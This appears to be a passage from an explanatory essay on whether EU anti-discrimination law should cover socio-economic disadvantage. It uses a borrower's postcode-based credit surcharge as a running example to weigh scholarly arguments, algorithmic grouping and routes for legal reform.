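Suppose 5% of borrowers in Marta's district default, compared with 3% elsewhere. If the bank pays 3% to borrow and loses 60% of each loan that defaults, as in the earlier examples, it must charge about €41 more in her district to break even on a one-year €3,000 loan. But suppose that among people with Marta's income, debts and payment record, 3.5% default in her district and 3% elsewhere. The bank then needs to charge her only about €10 more. The other €31 reflects her neighbours' finances rather than her own, which the bank could check.

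Some economists argue that competition will eliminate discrimination, because a rival can profit by lending to good customers whom others reject. De Schutter answers that businesses often follow their customers' prejudices, and that judging people by group averages saves effort. A bank might keep using postcodes because that is cheaper than examining each application. This justification is weak in consumer credit, since EU law already requires lenders to check income and expenses. A ban on unjustified postcode surcharges would therefore cost them little extra.

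### A status that changes

Poverty can be temporary, whereas people cannot normally change their ethnic origin. The Commission reports that about a third of people at risk of poverty leave that group every year, while others take their place. Poor people also have little in common apart from lacking money, and many would not call poverty part of their identity.

De Schutter concedes most of this but replies that poverty can still trap people, and that the prejudice exists even if its targets change. A landlord who rejects a tenant out of dislike for benefit claimants does the same harm whether or not the tenant will find a job next year.

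Whether people can change a characteristic does not decide whether the law protects it. As Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, the law protects religion even though people can change it, and music schools may select by talent even though people cannot choose it. A better test is whether decisions based on a characteristic often rest on stereotypes, or whether the group has long suffered exclusion. They say it is still debated whether decisions based on low income often rest on stereotypes.

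Defining socio-economic status is a more serious problem than the fact that it can change. Quebec's human rights commission defines "social condition" as a rank or class that others attribute to someone mainly because of income, occupation and education, which covers rich and poor alike. De Schutter prefers "socioeconomic disadvantage", which protects only people of low socio-economic status. A government could then tax wealth or reserve university places for poorer students without having to defend itself against discrimination claims from wealthy people, such as the Austrian pensioner in *YS v NK*.

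Suppose a nurse with a steady, average salary lives next door to Marta and loses the same number of points for her postcode. The narrower wording might not cover her because she is not disadvantaged, even though the bank has treated her as if she were. One solution is in a South African act, whose definition of socio-economic status includes a "perceived condition" of disadvantage, although the government had not yet added the ground to the act's main list when De Schutter wrote. EU legislators could use similar words, but they would have to make clear that a score can count as a perception.

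### Redistribution or anti-discrimination law

Some critics on the left, whose argument Ringelheim and Ganty discuss at length, think that making socio-economic status a protected ground would distract from raising wages, taxes and benefits. Between 1980 and 2018, the share of income going to the top 10% in Europe rose from 27% to 34%, while the share going to the bottom half fell from 25% to 21%. Anti-discrimination law expanded over much of the same period but did not prevent this rise in inequality.

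Ringelheim and Ganty reply that the timing does not show that one caused the other. They attribute much of the increase in inequality to lower taxes on high incomes and wealth, cuts in social spending and looser labour rules. They also argue that the two tools serve different purposes. Landlords can still reject people on benefits after benefits rise, and banning this discrimination does not increase what those people receive.

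This argument is convincing as long as nobody presents the ban as a cheap substitute for redistribution. If the bank had to drop the unsupported part of its surcharge, Marta would save €31, while a pay rise of €10 a month would be worth almost four times as much over the year. Ringelheim and Ganty call the ground a complement to redistribution and doubt that it could do much about the causes of poverty.

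A related objection is that judges would decide how governments spend money. British lone mothers twice challenged a cap on the benefits of people out of work, and the UK Supreme Court rejected both claims. In the first case, decided in 2015, Lord Reed wrote for the majority that such questions were mainly for elected institutions. De Schutter answers that elected institutions listen more to the rich. He cites a study of 136 countries from 1981 to 2011, which found that the rich gained political power relative to the poor as income inequality increased.

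That finding is a reason to distrust the political process, but it does not show that judges would set budgets better. The objection is much weaker in the bank's case, because no public budget is at stake and a court reviewing a postcode rule has to examine default rates and alternatives, as it does in other discrimination cases.

### Whether a longer list weakens the existing grounds

A short list of protected characteristics makes clear that certain distinctions are unacceptable. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that closed lists have the most symbolic value and keep trivial complaints out of court. Opponents of a new ground could add that racism is a graver wrong than discrimination over a bad credit score, and that treating the two alike makes racism seem less serious.

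Lists of protected characteristics have grown before. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights of 2000 names disability, age and sexual orientation, none of which the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 names. The law also does not have to protect every characteristic equally. EU law already accepts many more exceptions for age than for ethnic origin.

The main risk in protecting socio-economic status is that careless drafting could weaken protection on other grounds. If the EU put all grounds under one general defence so that banks could still consider income, a landlord could try to use the same defence to justify rejecting Roma tenants. Separate exceptions would avoid this. France already combines a broad defence for distinctions based on economic vulnerability outside work with a strict rule for ethnic origin.

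Funding is another practical concern. If the EU protected socio-economic status, equality bodies that already struggle to examine algorithms would also receive complaints on a ground that could affect a fifth of the population. Without more staff, they would have less time for complaints on other grounds.

### Open and closed lists

Besides adding a protected ground, legislators can decide whether courts may recognise further grounds, and whether businesses may defend themselves only with listed exceptions or with any good reason. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare the combinations of these choices. The table applies the main ones to the bank's postcode rule.

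| Grounds | Exceptions | Example | Marta's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Closed list | EU directives, for most direct discrimination | No claim, because a postcode is not a listed ground |
| Closed list | Any good reason | EU directives, for indirect discrimination | A claim only if the rule disadvantages a listed group, and the bank may justify it |
| Examples, with others possible | Any good reason | Article 21 of the Charter, Article 14 of the Convention | Can challenge the postcode rule itself where these provisions apply, and the bank may justify it |
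| No list | Any good reason | Article 20 of the Charter, on equality before the law | Can challenge any distinction, but has no listed ground to compare it with |

For algorithms, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend what they call a semi-closed list of grounds with open exceptions. Companies and courts can see from the listed examples which kinds of distinction are most suspicious. Because the list is not final, a claimant can challenge the use of a postcode or car brand directly, without first linking it to ethnic origin. She can also argue that a prediction was right about her group on average but wrong about her. Over time, courts could treat poverty as a suspicious ground and demand better reasons for using it.

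In theory, they would prefer a list of typical exceptions as well. They drop the list for algorithms because the same techniques are used to set prices, select job applicants and diagnose illnesses, and no legislature could foresee every legitimate use.

The main drawback is that a company could not know in advance which of hundreds of inputs it might have to defend. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius admit that some may find their system too flexible. They would therefore keep the existing, stricter laws and use the open clause as a safety net. National legislatures could put such a clause in a constitution or statute and let people invoke it against companies as well as public authorities.

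They advise against merely adding grounds to the closed lists, because software can use seemingly harmless data instead. This concern is less serious for poverty than for ethnic origin. If socio-economic disadvantage were a listed ground, Marta could use official income figures for each district to show that the postcode rule disadvantages poor people. Few countries have comparable figures on ethnic origin. A longer closed list would therefore work quite well against the bank's postcode rule, but would do little against a score that combines hundreds of weak signals.

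### Groups that only an algorithm creates

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) distinguishes unprotected groups that people understand, such as dog owners, gamblers or the poor, from those that a system forms from data such as mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels in a picture. Groups of the second kind may mean nothing to a human being.

She finds that neither kind fits the usual reasons for protecting a group. People who move a mouse in a certain way have no shared history of oppression, and nobody considers them inferior. A court would also struggle to find a better-treated group to compare them with.

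Wachter therefore focuses on control. A pupil who wants to go to university knows that grades matter and can work for them. An applicant cannot do the same if she does not know that a system has put her in a group, what the group means or when its boundaries will change. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability", because in practice the person cannot escape the group even though nothing about it is innate. She names five causes: opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntary and unnoticed membership, and the lack of a social concept for the group.

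Poor people fit this theory less neatly than the mouse users do. They have a recognisable social position and face documented prejudice, so the ordinary case for a protected ground is much stronger for them than for dog owners. Marta also knows her postcode, but she doesn't know that it lowers her score, and she has no cheap way to move.

Wachter's approach would help most where a score is unfair to someone who is neither poor nor in any listed group. It would require decision criteria to be stable, transparent, supported by evidence and ethically acceptable. She thinks AI makes these standards effectively impossible to meet. That seems too strong, since the French family benefits fund CNAF publishes the weights of its score and keeps them fixed for years. CNAF's model is simple, so her point may still hold for complex systems, but lenders could then be asked to use simple ones.

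The standards also do not settle the question of poverty. A bank could tell every applicant that it deducts 20 points from those in poor districts, never change the rule, and prove that the rule predicts defaults. People would then disagree only about the fourth standard, ethical acceptability, and for the same reasons as before.

### Changing Article 19

A general ban on socio-economic discrimination in work, housing, insurance and credit would require widening Article 19. Under Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union, a national government, the European Parliament or the Commission may propose an amendment. A majority of national leaders can agree to examine it, normally through a convention that includes members of national parliaments. All governments must then agree on the text, and every member state must ratify it.

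One state can delay Treaty change for a long time. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in June 2008 and approved it only in a second referendum in October 2009. There is also little enthusiasm for opening the Treaties. The European Parliament's request for a convention on Treaty reform in November 2023 passed by only 291 votes to 274.

The amendment alone would not help Marta, because Article 19 only lets the EU pass laws. The Council would still have to adopt a new directive unanimously, and the governments that have blocked the 2008 proposal could block this one too. Once national laws implementing it were in force, the bank would have to justify its postcode rule for every type of loan, and landlords and employers would have to justify theirs.

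### Rules for single industries

Laws based on Article 114, the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market, need only a qualified majority in the Council. That majority is at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority normally needs at least four states, so Germany, Italy and Czechia could not stop such a law without a fourth.

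The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is the obvious model for protecting socio-economic status. It requires a bank to have an objective reason for marking down a loan applicant because of her postcode. It does not cover mortgages, so a mortgage applicant from the same area could be marked down for the same reason and have no equivalent claim. Legislators could close that gap by adding a similar article to the 2014 Mortgage Credit Directive, and they could do the same in insurance law.

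However, Article 114 excludes rules on the rights and interests of employed people, so it cannot support a ban on rejecting job applicants for their accents. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because the EU had not shown that the whole ban improved the single market. A ban on discrimination by landlords could fail for the same reason, since most people rent a home in the country where they already live. A ban covering insurance and online lending may be easier to justify because these services cross borders more easily.

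The results of this route would be uneven, but it has already produced one binding rule on social origin and property, while Article 19 has produced none.

### Wider use of the Charter

The Court of Justice could extend protection to social origin and property without new legislation by applying its reasoning in *Egenberger*, a case about religion.

Marta's loan would make a good test case because EU law now governs discrimination in consumer credit, but the nurse's mortgage would be harder. EU law requires mortgage lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay, so the nurse could argue that the bank was acting in an area that EU law covers. The bank would cite *Kaltoft*, the obesity case, where a similar link was not enough to bring the dispute within EU law.

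No government can veto a judgment of the Court of Justice, but the Court can decide only the cases it receives, and a bank might learn years later that its credit scoring had been unlawful. Judges would also have little guidance on whether "property" includes a low income.

| Route | Who must agree | Marta's €3,000 loan | The nurse's mortgage | Jobs and rented homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider Article 19 and a new directive | Every government twice, the Parliament, and every state in ratification | Bank must justify the postcode rule | Same | Could cover both |
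| Industry rules under Article 114 | A qualified majority of governments, and the Parliament | Already covered by the 2023 directive | Needs a new article | Not jobs; rented homes doubtful |
| Wider reading of the Charter | The Court of Justice | Good chance that the Charter applies | Uncertain | Only where another EU rule governs the dispute |

Industry rules offer the best combination of speed and certainty for the postcode case, but they are poorly suited to protecting job applicants and tenants, who for now depend on national law.

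### The EU Anti-Poverty Strategy

The Commission adopted the EU's first anti-poverty strategy on 6 May 2026 to help eradicate poverty by 2050. An earlier target is for at least 15 million fewer people to be at risk of poverty or social exclusion by 2030. By 2025 the number had fallen by 3.5 million compared with 2019, so most of the reduction has to happen in the five years to 2030.

In the strategy, the European Commission accepts that people in poverty often face stigma or discrimination "due to their socio-economic background". It announces that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights will compare how member states' laws treat socio-economic status as a ground of discrimination, and will provide data on how poverty affects discrimination. The Commission does not propose a new protected ground, and the passage gives no deadline for the agency's work.

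The Agency does not appear to have published this analysis by the start of December 2026. *Racism and discrimination create barriers to integration, but most incidents go unreported* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2026) presents a report on racism that the Agency released on 24 November. The report draws on a 2022 survey of immigrants and their descendants, 54% of whom had experienced racism. Because the survey covered only these groups, it cannot show how often landlords or banks reject people in the general population for being poor.

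The anti-poverty group ATD Fourth World had already called on the Agency in October 2021 to study discrimination on grounds of poverty across Europe. *ATD Delegation Meets With EU Agency for Fundamental Rights* describes a meeting at which activists from Belgium, Bulgaria, France and Ireland made a similar request to the Agency's director. The planned analysis partly meets their demand, but because it compares laws, it will reveal less about people's experiences than the study they wanted.

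Social Platform, a network of civil society organisations, wants the strategy to address how poverty combines with other disadvantages, for example among Roma and migrants. Making socio-economic status a protected ground would help with this only if the law also allowed claims that combine several grounds. Otherwise a poor Roma woman might have to prove discrimination based on poverty, ethnic origin and sex separately.

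Equality bodies broadly support protection at national level. In *Other grounds*, Equinet, their European network, calls the addition of socio-economic status to national equality laws a "welcome development". Equinet (2011) had already urged its members to record poverty as a factor in discrimination complaints and to work with anti-poverty groups. Members can do both even where the law offers no remedy, and the records would show legislators how many people the existing grounds leave out.

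The European Parliament has backed the stalled 2008 proposal, which would not make poverty a protected ground. Business opinion is less clear. Ringelheim and Ganty recall that during the German debate on implementing the Racial Equality Directive, opponents objected that bans on private discrimination violate freedom of contract and property rights. Chambers Ireland has welcomed a socio-economic ground in Irish law but wants it clearly defined. Legislators could define it more easily in a rule for one industry, by listing which financial data a lender may use, than in a general clause for every business.
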